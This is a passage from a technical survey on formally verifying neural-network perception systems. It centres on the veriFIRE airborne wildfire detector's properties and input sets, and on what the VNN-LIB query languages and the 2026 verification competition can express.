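The veriFIRE team's other property requires an actual alert. An early fire seen from far away is almost a point, so the sensor's optics determine how its heat spreads over neighbouring pixels. Manufacturing differences mean that two sensors of the same model spread it slightly differently. The sensor's manufacturer supplies a function ψ(u, v, σ) that returns the resulting 5 × 5 patch of pixels, where (u, v) is the fire's position within the central pixel and σ is the amount of blur. Multiplying the patch by an intensity I gives the fire signal, and E_b plants that signal in the background b. Blur tolerance then requires:

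for every (u, v) in the allowed area, every σ in Σ and every I in [I₀, I₁], f(E_b(I·ψ(u, v, σ))) ≥ τ.

Of these properties, this one comes closest to "detects every wildfire". On one recorded background, it covers every point-like fire within the stated ranges, which the team derived from measurements and sensor limits. Curve C would violate it because 0.45 is below the threshold, but curve B would not, because blur tolerance allows the score to fall as long as the alert remains.

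Blur tolerance holds exactly when, for every position and amount of blur, the detector finds the fire at the lowest intensity, I₀, and satisfies detection preservation from that baseline up to I₁. Together, these two conditions mean that the detector finds the fire at every intensity in the range. With a proof of monotonicity for all these patterns, the verifier would need to check blur tolerance only at I₀. Without that proof, it has to search all the intensities as well as the positions and amounts of blur.

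### Detectors that pass without being useful

A detector that returns a score of 1 for every crop would be useless to a fire service, but a verifier would prove every property defined above for it. Its score never falls, so it satisfies local and global consistency, full monotonicity and anchored monotonicity. It always raises an alert, so it satisfies detection preservation and blur tolerance. Its decision never changes, so it is locally robust around every image.

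The properties need an accompanying false-alarm requirement to rule out the constant detector, which gives every crop the same score. Any threshold τ high enough to stop its false alarms also stops its alerts for real fires. The requirement has to be a rate that the developers measure on recorded flights, because "every crop without a fire scores below τ" would need Fire(x) again. The veriFIRE team uses such a rate to set τ.

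A false-alarm limit and monotonicity are not enough, because a detector that returns 0 for every crop raises no false alarms and satisfies every form of monotonicity. To rule it out, the specification must also require some fires to produce alerts, for example through blur tolerance on the recorded backgrounds or a measured detection rate of 95%. A sensible specification for the wildfire detector therefore needs a limit on false alarms, a minimum level of detection, and a monotonicity property for the guarantee that the clients asked for.

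### What other aviation projects chose

Other companies have chosen local robustness for their perception networks. In 2021, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, reported work by Imperial College London and Boeing on two networks. One classifies images as showing a vehicle, a person or an unfamiliar object. The researchers took 20 correctly classified images and gave the verifier two hours for each query:

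| ε | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The network was provably robust on all 20 images only when ε was very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a camera records 256 levels of brightness, one level is about 0.004, and this ε was about a fortieth of that. No other image from such a camera would fall inside the proved set. These results are from 2021, and verifiers have improved since, but a faster verifier wouldn't make such a small ε more useful.

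The other Boeing network predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground, using the position, heading and speed of each. For 50 situations that ended in a collision, the researchers required the predicted probability to stay at or above 0.75 under small changes to these inputs. The verifier found violations in 5 of them at the largest ε. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that some of the changed inputs may describe situations in which the aircraft should continue landing. If so, the property classed correct predictions as violations. Local robustness is a suitable property only if the correct answer is the same throughout the set, and somebody who knows the domain has to confirm this even when ε is the only number they choose. The researchers end by calling for richer specifications, especially for perception systems.

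Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), from Airbus and the Hebrew University, took a step in that direction in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. They tested a network that recognises objects on runways against changes in noise, brightness and contrast. Noise changes each pixel independently, as in ordinary local robustness. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, so a single number describes it, as α describes the strength of a fire. The classifier was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. A brightness property would also make sense for wildfires, because the ground is warmer on some flights than on others.

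Elboher and colleagues also give a reason to keep local robustness even when clients find it uninteresting, which is that regulators such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency might require confirmed robustness before certifying a network. A company may therefore need one property for its clients and another for the regulator. Collins Aerospace already asks for both kinds in a benchmark for a network that estimates how long an aircraft component will last. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as including local robustness, monotonicity around a given input, and "if-then" properties that require the estimate to fall within an expected range. Engineers can write the if-then properties because the inputs are sensor readings whose expected ranges they can state.

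### What each property gives the user

All the properties below except global consistency apply to one recorded image or background at a time.

| Property | What the user can rely on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Pixel changes of up to ε don't alter the decision | Whether the decision was right, and what happens when a fire grows by more than ε |
| Full monotonicity | A stronger fire never scores lower than a weaker one, so a fire detected at any intensity in range stays detected as it grows | Whether the detector ever raises an alert |
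| Global consistency | Full monotonicity, without limits on intensity, for every fire pattern and background in the stated sets | Whether those sets include what the aircraft will meet, and whether the detector ever raises an alert |
| Anchored monotonicity | No stronger fire scores below the baseline fire | Fires missed at baseline, which the detector may find at medium strength and lose again; a violation may also be harmless |
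| Detection preservation | If the detector finds the baseline fire, it finds every stronger one in range | Everything about fires that it misses at baseline |
| Blur tolerance | An alert for every position, blur and intensity in the stated ranges | Fires weaker than I₀ or too large to count as points, and how the score changes above τ |
| Any of these | | False alarms, other backgrounds, and fires for which the first network proposes no region |

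## Defining the set of inputs the property covers

If the input set leaves out images that the detector will receive in service, a proof doesn't apply to them. If it includes images that no sensor could record, the verifier may refute the property with one of those. A practical way to define a set is to write a recipe that turns a few numbers into an image, and give each number a range:

X = {g(p) : p in P}.

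Here g is the recipe and P contains the allowed values of the numbers. For the monotonicity properties, p is just the intensity factor α, and g is the planting step.

### Planting a fire in a recorded background

The background crops come from infrared flight logs that cover varying environmental conditions. The aircraft moves between a crop's two frames, so software aligns the earlier frame with the later one and interpolates its pixel values.

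Planting changes only the second frame, which matches the network's task of recognising fires that have just appeared. The first network also proposes regions because something in them has changed.

Addition is a fair model of an early fire because a pixel records the total heat from the ground it covers. Suppose that the ground alone gives a reading of B, that a fire filling the whole pixel would give F, and that the actual fire fills a fraction a of it. The sensor then reads

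(1 − a)·B + a·F.

Adding the fire's contribution to the recorded background gives B + a·F instead. This is too high by a·B, because the recording still includes the ground that the fire now covers. The error is 2% of the ground's reading if the fire fills 2% of the pixel, and all of it if the fire fills the whole pixel, in which case the planted image would show the ground's texture through the flames.

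According to the 2022 *veriFIRE* paper, adding simulated fires to recorded backgrounds is common practice and acceptable to Elbit's clients. In the monotonicity queries, the fire's strength is multiplied by a factor α that ranges from 1 to 2. If the extra strength comes from a larger burning area, a fire that fills 2% of a pixel grows to at most 4%, and adding its signal to the background still works well. If α could reach 50, the same fire would fill the pixel.

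The resulting sets are very thin. For one background and one target pattern, the images form a line segment in a 1,250-dimensional space. The 2026 *veriFIRE* paper pairs each of its 2,011 backgrounds with one pattern, which gives 2,011 segments. If the patterns all differ, combining every pattern with every background would give about 4 million. Each recording also contains the sensor noise of that moment. An image of the same fire over the same ground a second later would contain different noise, so it would lie off the segment and the proof would not strictly apply to it.

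### The blur function

The recipe for blur tolerance plants the 5 × 5 patch that the manufacturer's function ψ(u, v, σ) returns. The energy that falls outside the patch is negligible. The function comes from an optical simulation. (It is too complicated for current verifiers, so the team replaces it with a small network in the queries.)

To see how much position and blur matter, suppose that the blur is Gaussian and that σ is its standard deviation in pixels. The pixel containing the fire then receives this share of the energy:

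| Position of the fire | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the pixel | 47% | 28% |
| Corner of the pixel | 23% | 18% |

The same fire could therefore produce a peak 2.6 times as high in the best case as in the worst, which is a bigger difference than the doubling of intensity in the monotonicity queries.

Both u and v run from −0.5 to 0.5, which covers the whole pixel. A fire outside this range would belong to a neighbouring pixel, and the crop should be centred there. The recipe always places the patch in the middle of the crop, so it relies on the first network to centre the crop correctly. If the crop is one pixel off, the image falls outside the set.

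According to the 2026 paper, laboratory measurements confirmed that the error in ψ is negligible compared with sensor noise. This comparison depends on the fire's intensity, I, because the recipe multiplies ψ by I, so the resulting error grows with I. An error of 0.1% of the fire's energy is a tenth of the noise level for a fire 100 times as strong as the noise, but equals the noise level for a fire 1,000 times as strong. The manufacturer should therefore include fires at the upper limit, I₁, in the check.

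The paper also gives sensor movement as a cause of blur. Movement smears a point along a line, but ψ has no input for direction, so the set doesn't clearly include these streaks.

### Where the numbers come from

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold τ | Set to suit the client | False-alarm rate on recorded flights without fires |
| Minimum intensity I₀ | Confidential | Monte Carlo tests of the detector |
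| Maximum intensity I₁ | Confidential | Limits of the sensor and its manufacture |
| Range of blur Σ | Confidential | Differences between manufactured sensors |
| Position (u, v) | −0.5 to 0.5 each way | Width of a pixel |
| Intensity factor α | 1 to 2 | The team's choice |

Three of the ranges are confidential, so an outsider cannot tell how wide a variety of fires and sensors the blur proofs cover. A client would need to see those ranges before relying on the proofs.

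To set τ, the team measured the scores of regions that the system proposed on flights without fires. If such flights produce 1,000 regions an hour and a client accepts one false alarm every ten hours, the team can let one region in 10,000 reach τ. With 100,000 recorded regions, the team would set τ so that only the ten highest scores reach it.

A client who wants fewer false alarms needs a higher τ, which changes the blur property. A proof that the score is always at least τ also holds for any lower threshold, but not for a higher one, so the team would have to rerun the blur queries. The proofs of anchored monotonicity would remain valid because that property doesn't depend on τ.

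### A sampled minimum at the edge of a universal claim

The team used Monte Carlo tests, which run the detector on many randomly generated cases, to find a satisfactory minimum intensity I₀ that the detector classified correctly. The blur tolerance property covers every case in a range of intensities, and this sampled value is the lower bound of that range.

A detector that misses 0.3% of fires at I₀ still has about a 5% chance of finding all 1,000 in a random sample (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That miss rate might satisfy the client, but a single miss is enough to refute blur tolerance.

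A verifier also searches for the worst combination of values, which in the Gaussian example is probably a fire at the corner of its pixel on the blurriest sensor. Only about one random test in 1,000 would come close to that combination, because 1% of positions lie within 0.05 pixels of a corner in both directions, and a tenth of those cases would also have σ in the top tenth of its range.

The team should therefore expect counterexamples near I₀, which may show only that I₀ is too low for a claim about every case. A missed fire well above I₀ is more worrying. A single result doesn't distinguish the two situations, because a verifier returns any counterexample it finds, not necessarily the one with the strongest fire. The team could repeat the query with the lower limit at 1.2 or 1.5 times I₀ and see where the property becomes provable. That would give a guaranteed detection intensity for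 each background. The user must know about the higher limit, because a fire takes longer to reach it and the guarantee starts later.

Deliberately specifying less than the full requirement can be good practice. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Virginia traffic law against following another vehicle too closely. Its test requirement applies only when the vehicle ahead is within 10 metres, which is closer than the law allows, and forbids the car to accelerate but does not require it to brake. Any violation of the requirement therefore also violates the law. A wildfire team could similarly set a minimum fire intensity, high enough that everyone agrees missing such a fire is a fault.

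### Pixel changes and geometric changes

Other ways of defining the input set could replace or extend veriFIRE's. A ball of pixel changes, the set used for local robustness, suits sensor noise because noise affects each pixel separately. The manufacturer's noise figure could be used to set ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel, but ε would have to be large. If the noise is Gaussian, about 97% of crops have at least one pixel more than three standard deviations from its expected value. A limit of five standard deviations would cover all but about one crop in 1,400.

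A ball that wide would probably include images without the fire, because the detector has to find fires that are only slightly stronger than the noise and background clutter.

In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead rotate, scale, shear or shift the image and change its brightness and contrast, each within an interval. They compute each pixel of the new image by finding the corresponding point in the original, blending the values of the four nearest pixels, multiplying the result by a contrast factor and adding a brightness offset.

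As the angle of rotation changes, a pixel's value follows a curve with kinks, which most verifiers cannot handle directly. Batten and colleagues therefore enclose the curve between several straight lines. The enclosed set contains every rotated image, plus extra images that no rotation would produce. A proof over this set covers every rotated image, but a counterexample may be one of the extra images. Simpler enclosures contain more of them, and Batten and colleagues' tighter method resolved up to 32% more cases than earlier ones.

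A wildfire team could use the same method to shift only the earlier frame by a fraction of a pixel, so that the set includes inputs with small alignment errors.

### Blur as a kernel

A kernel is a small grid of weights that says how much each neighbouring pixel contributes to the new value of a pixel. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, control the kernel with a number z, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full blur). For camera shake along a 45° diagonal, their 3 × 3 kernel is:

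| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | z/3 |
| 0 | 1 − 2z/3 | 0 |
| z/3 | 0 | 0 |

The weights always add up to 1, so the blur preserves overall brightness. At z = 0.5, a fire that would add 90 units to one pixel without blur adds 60 to that pixel and 15 to each of two diagonal neighbours. At z = 1, it adds 30 to each of the three. Every pixel value changes in proportion to z, so the images form a line segment and the verifier needs no enclosure. The images in veriFIRE's monotonicity queries also form a line segment.

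This kernel describes the directional streaks that ψ leaves out. It also blurs the whole image, whereas ψ spreads only the fire. Spreading only the fire is correct when modelling the optics, because a recorded background has already passed through a lens, but movement would blur both the fire and the background.

Brückner and Lomuscio compared their method with an older one that covers all kernels of a given size with weights between 0 and 1. The older method lets each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values in its neighbourhood. It proved none of the properties on four groups of image classifiers, even for 3 × 3 kernels. The new method, applied to specific 3 × 3 kernels, proved at least 42 of 45 properties on one of those groups at every strength tested. The older method's input set would be useless for fires, because the lowest value near a one-pixel fire is the background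 value, so the set includes an image with the fire removed.

An input set can also be too narrow. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* that kernels for shakes at 0° and 45° don't cover a shake at 30°. Their input set lets the kernel weights vary separately and adds independent pixel noise. Across five image classifiers, noise alone produced counterexamples in 0–20% of cases, and the combined set did so in 65–99%.

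Widening the set can only add counterexamples, so these figures don't show that the classifiers would fail more often in service. The weights in the wider set don't have to add up to 1, so it includes changes in brightness that no blur would cause. Duong and colleagues counted only counterexamples that a perceptual similarity measure rated as close to the original, but an image can look similar to the original even if no camera would record it.

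### Sets that depend on another model

Some variation, such as fog or snow, has no simple formula. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train a generative network to produce it. The generator G takes an image x₀ and a short list of numbers z, and the input set is

{G(x₀, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

The verifier then analyses the generator and the classifier as one network. Wu and colleagues tested this on small images of digits and everyday objects, with changes such as fog, blur and brightness.

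They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. If training goes well, a real foggy image will probably lie close to some image in the set, but it may still lie outside the set. When the verifier finds a counterexample, someone has to determine whether the error comes from the classifier or the generator. For wildfires, it would be safer to let the generator vary only the background and then add the fire by formula, so that the generator cannot erase it.

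Another possibility is a vision-language model, which compares images with text. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou and colleagues use one called CLIP to judge conditions such as whether a rover has encountered a traffic cone. A condition counts as true if the similarity between the image and a caption exceeds 0.4. They warn that such models still handle complex spatial relationships poorly.

In principle, "similarity to 'a new wildfire' exceeds 0.4" could serve as the missing formula Fire(x). But the verifier would have to analyse CLIP as well as the detector, and it could refute the property with a meaningless pattern that CLIP happens to match to the caption. The method is better suited to sorting recorded images, a use that Mavridou and colleagues propose.

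Mozumder and colleagues generate test images from written requirements. They break a requirement into standard terms, such as "in the same lane", and label the training images with those terms automatically. They then fine-tune an image generator on the images that meet the requirement's condition, use it to generate new images, and check the tested network's output on each. Without fine-tuning, the generator produced images with cars driving the wrong way and images from the wrong camera height.

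The method found faults when tried on 23 requirements, but it samples images and so cannot prove that none remain. It could still give a wildfire team backgrounds to test, as long as the recordings include enough labelled examples.

Each input set needs someone to vouch that it matches the world:

| Input set | What has to be true | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| veriFIRE's planted fires | A fire adds to its background, and ψ matches real sensors | Elbit and its clients for planting; the sensor maker for ψ |
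| Ball of pixel changes | Any combination of changes up to ε can occur | The sensor maker for the size of the noise, but nobody for every pattern |
| Geometric changes | An interpolated image resembles a new recording | Engineers who have measured the ranges of movement |
| Blur kernel | Real blur follows the chosen kernels | Engineers who have measured the optics and vibration |
| Generative model | The generator has learned the real variation | People who know the training data and inspect the output |
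| Vision-language model | The similarity score reflects what the image shows | People who have compared its judgements with labelled images |
| Images from requirement text | The labels are right and the images realistic | People who have compared them with real recordings |

### Assumptions left outside the set

Even a well-chosen set depends on conditions that its ranges don't describe, such as the alignment of the two frames. Suppose a warm rock reads 30 and the cooler ground next to it reads 10. If the earlier frame is misaligned by a quarter of a pixel, the ground pixel next to the rock reads 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15 in that frame. The stationary rock then produces a change of 5 between frames, which could hide a faint fire or look like one. The recorded crops include the alignment errors that occurred on those flights, but the proofs don't cover larger ones.

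The sets also assume that the earlier frame contains no fire. In service, a slowly growing fire may already be faintly visible in it, and a preprocessing algorithm then estimates the baseline to reduce the effect. If a fraction r of the target pattern remains, the network receives

(b⁽¹⁾ + r·t, b⁽²⁾ + α·t),

and for any r above zero this image lies outside the set. The team could include it by giving r a range of its own, say from 0 to 0.2. The recipe would still be linear, but someone would have to measure how much of a fire the preprocessing leaves behind.

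Extra parameters of this kind cannot supply backgrounds that nobody has recorded. A proof for one crop does not cover the next crop from the same flight, let alone a landscape the aircraft has never flown over. The specification should therefore list the terrain, seasons, times of day and sensors behind the recordings, so that users know where the evidence comes from and engineers know which conditions to monitor in service.

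## What verification tools can express and what industry asks for

After choosing a property and an input set, a team has to write both in a language that a verifier accepts. Many verifiers support VNN-LIB because VNN-COMP has used it since the competition's second year. Until recently, the version in use was 1.0, which reflects the field's early focus on local robustness.

### A query in VNN-LIB 1.0

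Suppose that a planted fire scores 0.60 at its baseline intensity and that τ is 0.5. The query for detection preservation, with α between 1 and 2, takes three lines:

```
(assert (>= X0 1.0))
(assert (<= X0 2.0))
(assert (< Y0 0.5))
```

The operator comes before its arguments, so the first line means that X0 is at least 1. Names beginning with X are the network's inputs, and names beginning with Y are its outputs. The first two lines give the range of α, and the third describes a violation, a score below the threshold. UNSAT means that the detector finds the fire at every intensity in the range.

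The query is this short only because the team has built the planting step into the network, making α the only input. A local robustness query on the original detector needs a lower and an upper bound for each of the 1,250 pixel values, for a total of 2,500 constraints, plus the one on the score.

The file does not identify the network, which the user supplies separately as an ONNX file. The format assumes one network with one input array and one output array. The constraints are mostly bounds on single inputs, plus bounds on outputs or comparisons between outputs, joined by "and" and "or".

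Even a relation between an input and an output can be hard to express. The competition benchmark LinearizeNN requires the output of an aircraft taxiing controller to stay close to a linear function of its input. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the explanation given by the benchmark's proposers, who added a connection that copies the inputs into the network's output because VNN-LIB couldn't express this requirement.

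Version 1.0 also had no formal definition of its syntax. Each tool's developers wrote their own parser, and the parsers accept slightly different files.

### What version 2.0 adds

A message on the mailing list *vnn-list* announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB in December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* set out its theory in May 2026. A query now begins by declaring its networks, with a name, shape and numeric type for each input and output. It can declare several networks, or one network with several inputs, such as an image and a table of flight data, and it can constrain the values in a hidden layer.

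The new version has a formal semantics, which defines exactly what mathematical problem each query represents. Its developers used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to check that the definitions are consistent. The numeric type specifies whether the verifier may treat the network's rounded arithmetic as exact.

The assertions remain quantifier-free, which means that they cannot contain "for every" or "there is". The query as a whole supplies a single "is there an input such that ...". That is enough for a property of the form "for every input", because its violation is one input. It is not enough for a property that mixes the two, such as:

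for every background in the set, there is an intensity up to α = 2 at which the detector raises an alert.

A violation would be a background on which the detector stays below τ at every intensity, so the query would need a "for every intensity" nested inside a "there is a background".

### CAISAR and Vehicle

Two projects let users write specifications in a higher-level language, which a compiler turns into queries for verifiers. CAISAR, from the French research institute CEA List, extends an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. Users can load networks and datasets by file name and apply the networks inside formulas. One example from Alberti and colleagues requires the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 for every input in a given range. When a verifier's language can't express part of the specification, CAISAR adds that part to the network file. It can send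 the resulting queries to nine verification tools.

The other project, Vehicle, focuses on the difference between the quantities a person reasons about and the numbers a network receives. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey describe its compiler in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*. VNN-LIB allows only the networks' variables, so the compiler must solve for the user's variables and eliminate them.

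For a planted fire, the user's variable is α. Suppose the brightest pixel has the value x₁ = 0.2 + 0.3α and its neighbour has x₂ = 0.1 + 0.15α. Solving the first equation gives α = (x₁ − 0.2)/0.3, so a range from 1 to 2 for α becomes a range from 0.5 to 0.8 for x₁. Substituting into the second gives x₂ = 0.5x₁, and the query then contains only pixels. A verifier that starts from a separate interval for each pixel would lose this equation, and could return a "fire" in which one pixel brightens and the other doesn't. The veriFIRE team kept α as the input instead of eliminating it, and moved the pixels inside the network.

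Vehicle compiled ten properties of ACAS Xu, a family of small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, into 42 queries in about half a second. It rejects specifications that mix "for every" and "there is", and it fails if it can't solve for the user's variables.

Papers from the Vehicle and CAISAR projects differ on what CAISAR can do. Daggitt and colleagues list it among the languages limited to a single application of a single network, but Alberti and colleagues give examples that use two networks. They may differ partly over whether merging networks internally counts as support. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, which has contributors from both projects, reports that CAISAR handles several networks and connects to many more tools than Vehicle does.

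### Two runs, or two versions, of a network

Full monotonicity compares the scores of two fires, so it needs two runs of the detector. Version 1.0 has names for only one set of inputs and outputs. In version 2.0, after a line that gives the version number, the query looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [1])
  (declare-output S real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
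  (declare-input B real [1])
  (declare-output T real [1]))
(assert (>= B[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= A[0] 2.0))
(assert (>= A[0] B[0]))
(assert (< S[0] T[0]))
```

The network f again takes an intensity factor and returns a score, and "equal-to" makes g a second run of f. A is the stronger fire and B the weaker one, so the last line holds when the stronger fire gets a lower score.

Before version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, users had to merge two copies of the network into one file. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0*, this prevents a verifier from reusing results from one copy on the other. The merged file also differs from the one the company deploys.

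A similar query could compare two versions of a detector. The veriFIRE team uses counterexamples to guide retraining, and a client might want assurance that the retrained network still finds every planted fire the old one found. A violation is an intensity at which the old network scores at least τ and the new one scores below τ. Version 2.0 covers this case with the declaration "isomorphic-to", for networks with the same structure but different weights.

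### Networks in sequence

A fire service cares whether the whole system reports a fire, which in veriFIRE depends on two networks. Version 2.0 can connect networks by requiring the output of one to equal the input of the next. This works for an encoder and a decoder, where the decoder takes the encoder's output directly as its input.

The first veriFIRE network instead proposes a region, and software then cuts out a crop there. VNN-LIB 2.0 can refer to the pixel X[0,2], but the positions have to be fixed numbers in the file, so a query cannot use a position that a network has just computed. The team could list all possible positions and join them with "or". In a frame of 640 × 512 pixels, a 25 × 25 crop fits in

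616 × 488 = 300,608 places,

and each would need its own 625 equations per frame, before any alignment of the two frames.

The same problem arose with a database index in NN4Sys, a competition benchmark on networks inside computer systems. In the index's original design, a first network's prediction determines which of several second-stage networks runs next. NN4Sys replaces all of these with one larger network trained for the purpose. Verifiers can analyse the larger network, but a proof about it doesn't carry over to the original design.

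### Sensor physics

The arithmetic in VNN-LIB 2.0 is limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it can express polynomials but not the exponential that a Gaussian blur needs. Even polynomials are of limited use in practice, since few verifiers accept non-linear constraints, according to Daggitt and colleagues.

Users can instead move the physics into the network file. The benchmark ml4acopf concerns networks that predict how to run an electricity grid, and its properties involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the developers added a second part to each network that calculates how much the prediction violates the physical constraints. The property then only has to limit that number. The verifier must now handle sines and cosines inside the network, which α,β-CROWN can do.

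Another workaround is a surrogate network, like the one that stands in for the blur function ψ in the *veriFIRE* queries. To keep trigonometric functions out of the query, the LSNC-ReLU benchmark uses a small ReLU network trained to approximate the equations of motion of a quadrotor drone.

### Probabilities

Nineteen of RTX's 21 requirements contained a probability. VNN-LIB cannot express one, because a query defines which inputs are possible but not how often they occur.

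NNV and n2v, two tools from Vanderbilt University, offer conformal prediction for networks that are too large for their usual analysis. This method runs the network on a random sample of inputs and uses the results to calculate a range that will contain a new output with a stated probability. Kaulen and colleagues report the NNV team's caution that the guarantees are only probabilistic. The stated probability applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. If the tool samples all blur levels equally but most sensors have little blur, a stated probability of 95% does not mean that the range will contain the network's output for 95% of real fires.

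Ordinary proofs can also yield a probability if someone supplies how often each condition occurs. Suppose a team divides the allowed positions, blurs and intensities into 100 boxes that are equally likely in service, and a verifier proves blur tolerance on 96 of them. The detector then finds at least 96% of such fires on that background, even if it misses every fire in the other four boxes.

### Behaviour over time

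A fire service might ask for an alert within three frames of a fire's appearance. VNN-LIB has no construct for time, but version 2.0 would allow three runs of the detector, one for each new frame. The verifier would then check whether all three scores can stay below τ. Someone would also have to specify how the fire and the background change between frames while the aircraft moves.

This works only for a small, fixed number of steps. A limit of 52 false alarms a month would need a run for every crop the system examines that month.

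Engineers can prove that a control system settles down over unlimited time by using a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of the system. If that number falls at every step, the system settles down, so a proof about one step covers all later ones. LSNC-ReLU checks such a function for a quadrotor steered by a neural network. The method relies on equations that predict the next state from the current one, but no equation predicts what ground an aircraft will fly over next.

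CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, and NNV can also analyze a network together with the machine it controls over a period of time. They need a model of the machine for the same reason.

### Image content and unseen backgrounds

A new query language makes it easier to use a second network as a stand-in for the formula Fire(x), which the language doesn't supply. A query could search for a crop that another classifier scores above 0.9 as a fire and the detector scores below τ.

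The competition benchmark cGAN uses one network to check another. A generator produces a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The specification requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. The proposers joined the two networks into one with five inputs, which is small enough for verifiers to attempt. Even if a verifier proves the specification, the picture could still show the vehicle at the wrong distance, because the second network's estimate could be wrong too. Similarly, a second classifier trained on the same simulator as a wildfire detector might miss the same faint fires.

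No formula describes the set of all possible backgrounds, so the veriFIRE team wrote one query for each recorded crop. VNN-LIB can't refer to a dataset, so a script has to generate all 2,011 files. In CAISAR or Vehicle, a single line can apply a property to every image in a dataset. That removes a source of clerical errors, but the property still covers only the recorded backgrounds.

### Lists of boxes

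Object detectors take a whole frame and return a list of boxes, each with a position and a score. The length of this list varies from frame to frame, but VNN-LIB 2.0 requires every output to have a fixed shape.

Many object detectors first compute a fixed number of candidate boxes, then remove those that score below a threshold and those that overlap a higher-scoring box. A team can therefore state its property about the candidates: for a fire planted at a known position, at least one candidate near that position reaches the threshold.

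The removal step can undo this guarantee. If the fire's candidate scores 0.7 and overlaps a hot roof's candidate that scores 0.8, only the roof stays on the list. A proof about the final list would have to include the removal step, which verifiers may not support. Agate, a new entrant in 2026, couldn't handle any operation whose output size depends on the input.

The difficulty would affect veriFIRE if the team wanted to verify the first network, because that network can propose any number of regions in a frame. The second network returns a single score, which suits VNN-LIB well.

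### Which verifiers accept version 2.0

In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the 2.0 files and fell back to version 1.0 for the rest. Four benchmarks in the extended track existed only in version 2.0. Two of them compare networks or runs from the ACAS Xu family, one for monotonicity and one for networks with the same structure. The other two involve non-linear cruise control and a network with several kinds of input.

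| Verifier | Evidence of support for VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2026 |
|---|---|
| PyRAT | Its developers added several networks, several inputs and more complex properties; entered all four benchmarks |
| α,β-CROWN, n2v, SuperSimple, Vibecheck | Entered all four |
| CORA | Entered the two ACAS Xu benchmarks |
| Agate | Reads version 2.0, but not strict inequalities such as "<"; entered none of the four |
| ACT, Bright, NeuralSAT, nnenum, NNV | Entered none of the four |
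| SobolBox | Reads version 1.0 |

A verifier can enter a benchmark without solving it, so a team that wants to prove full monotonicity should first try its verifier on a few queries. The four benchmarks contain 200 of the competition's 3,618 queries, or about 5.5%. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 next year, which would give the remaining developers a reason to support it.

The competition has always included properties other than local robustness. The 2025 edition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, including Collins Aerospace's component-life network, NN4Sys, LinearizeNN, cGAN and ml4acopf, and those five returned in 2026. NN4Sys includes monotonicity for networks that estimate the size of a database query's result, where a larger input should never give a smaller estimate. But four of the five contain a network that was enlarged, merged or retrained to suit the verifiers,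 and Collins's monotonicity properties apply only near a given input.

### Why the gap exists

One explanation is that the languages and benchmarks have been too narrow. Alberti and colleagues argue that VNN-LIB inherited the field's focus on local robustness. The competition's rules may reinforce that focus. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participating tool teams vote for it, and the four benchmarks that require VNN-LIB 2.0 all went to the extended track. The rules also limit the combined time for a benchmark to six hours, although two benchmarks exceeded this in 2026. The veriFIRE team allowed four hours for each blur query, so a benchmark within the limit could include only one such query.

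The other explanation is that richer queries take too much computation to solve. The blur tolerance results support this. The team had already used its surrogate network to express blur tolerance in the existing format, so the language was no longer an obstacle, but 1,251 of the 2,011 queries still timed out. The anchored monotonicity queries on the same detector all finished within five minutes.

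The blur queries have four free numbers, while anchored monotonicity has one. If a verifier had to cut each number's range into 100 pieces to get tight enough bounds, anchored monotonicity would need 100 pieces and the blur queries would need 100 million. The blur queries also include a second network. Repeating a network adds work too, because a second copy raises the maximum number of on-off combinations from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ. Daggitt and colleagues' compiler therefore looks for runs that must receive the same input and merges them.

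The obstacle to verifying blur tolerance is more likely to be the computation required, which a more expressive language won't reduce. The narrow language is more likely to have been the obstacle for full monotonicity. That property has only two free numbers and can be stated in a few lines in version 2.0, so it would be a good first use of the new format for the wildfire detector. Properties involving image content, unseen backgrounds or the frequency of different fires lack a definition or a measurement, which neither a more expressive language nor a faster verifier can provide.

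| Kind of specification | Support in 2026 | Usual workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs or two versions of a network | VNN-LIB 2.0, CAISAR and Vehicle; six verifiers entered such a benchmark | Merge the copies into one file, or compare with a fixed baseline |
| Networks in sequence | The same languages, if one network's output is the next one's input; VNN-LIB 2.0 has no computed crop positions | Merge the networks, train a single replacement, or verify only the last one |
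| Non-linear sensor physics | Polynomials in VNN-LIB 2.0, which few verifiers accept | Put the formula inside the network, or train a surrogate |
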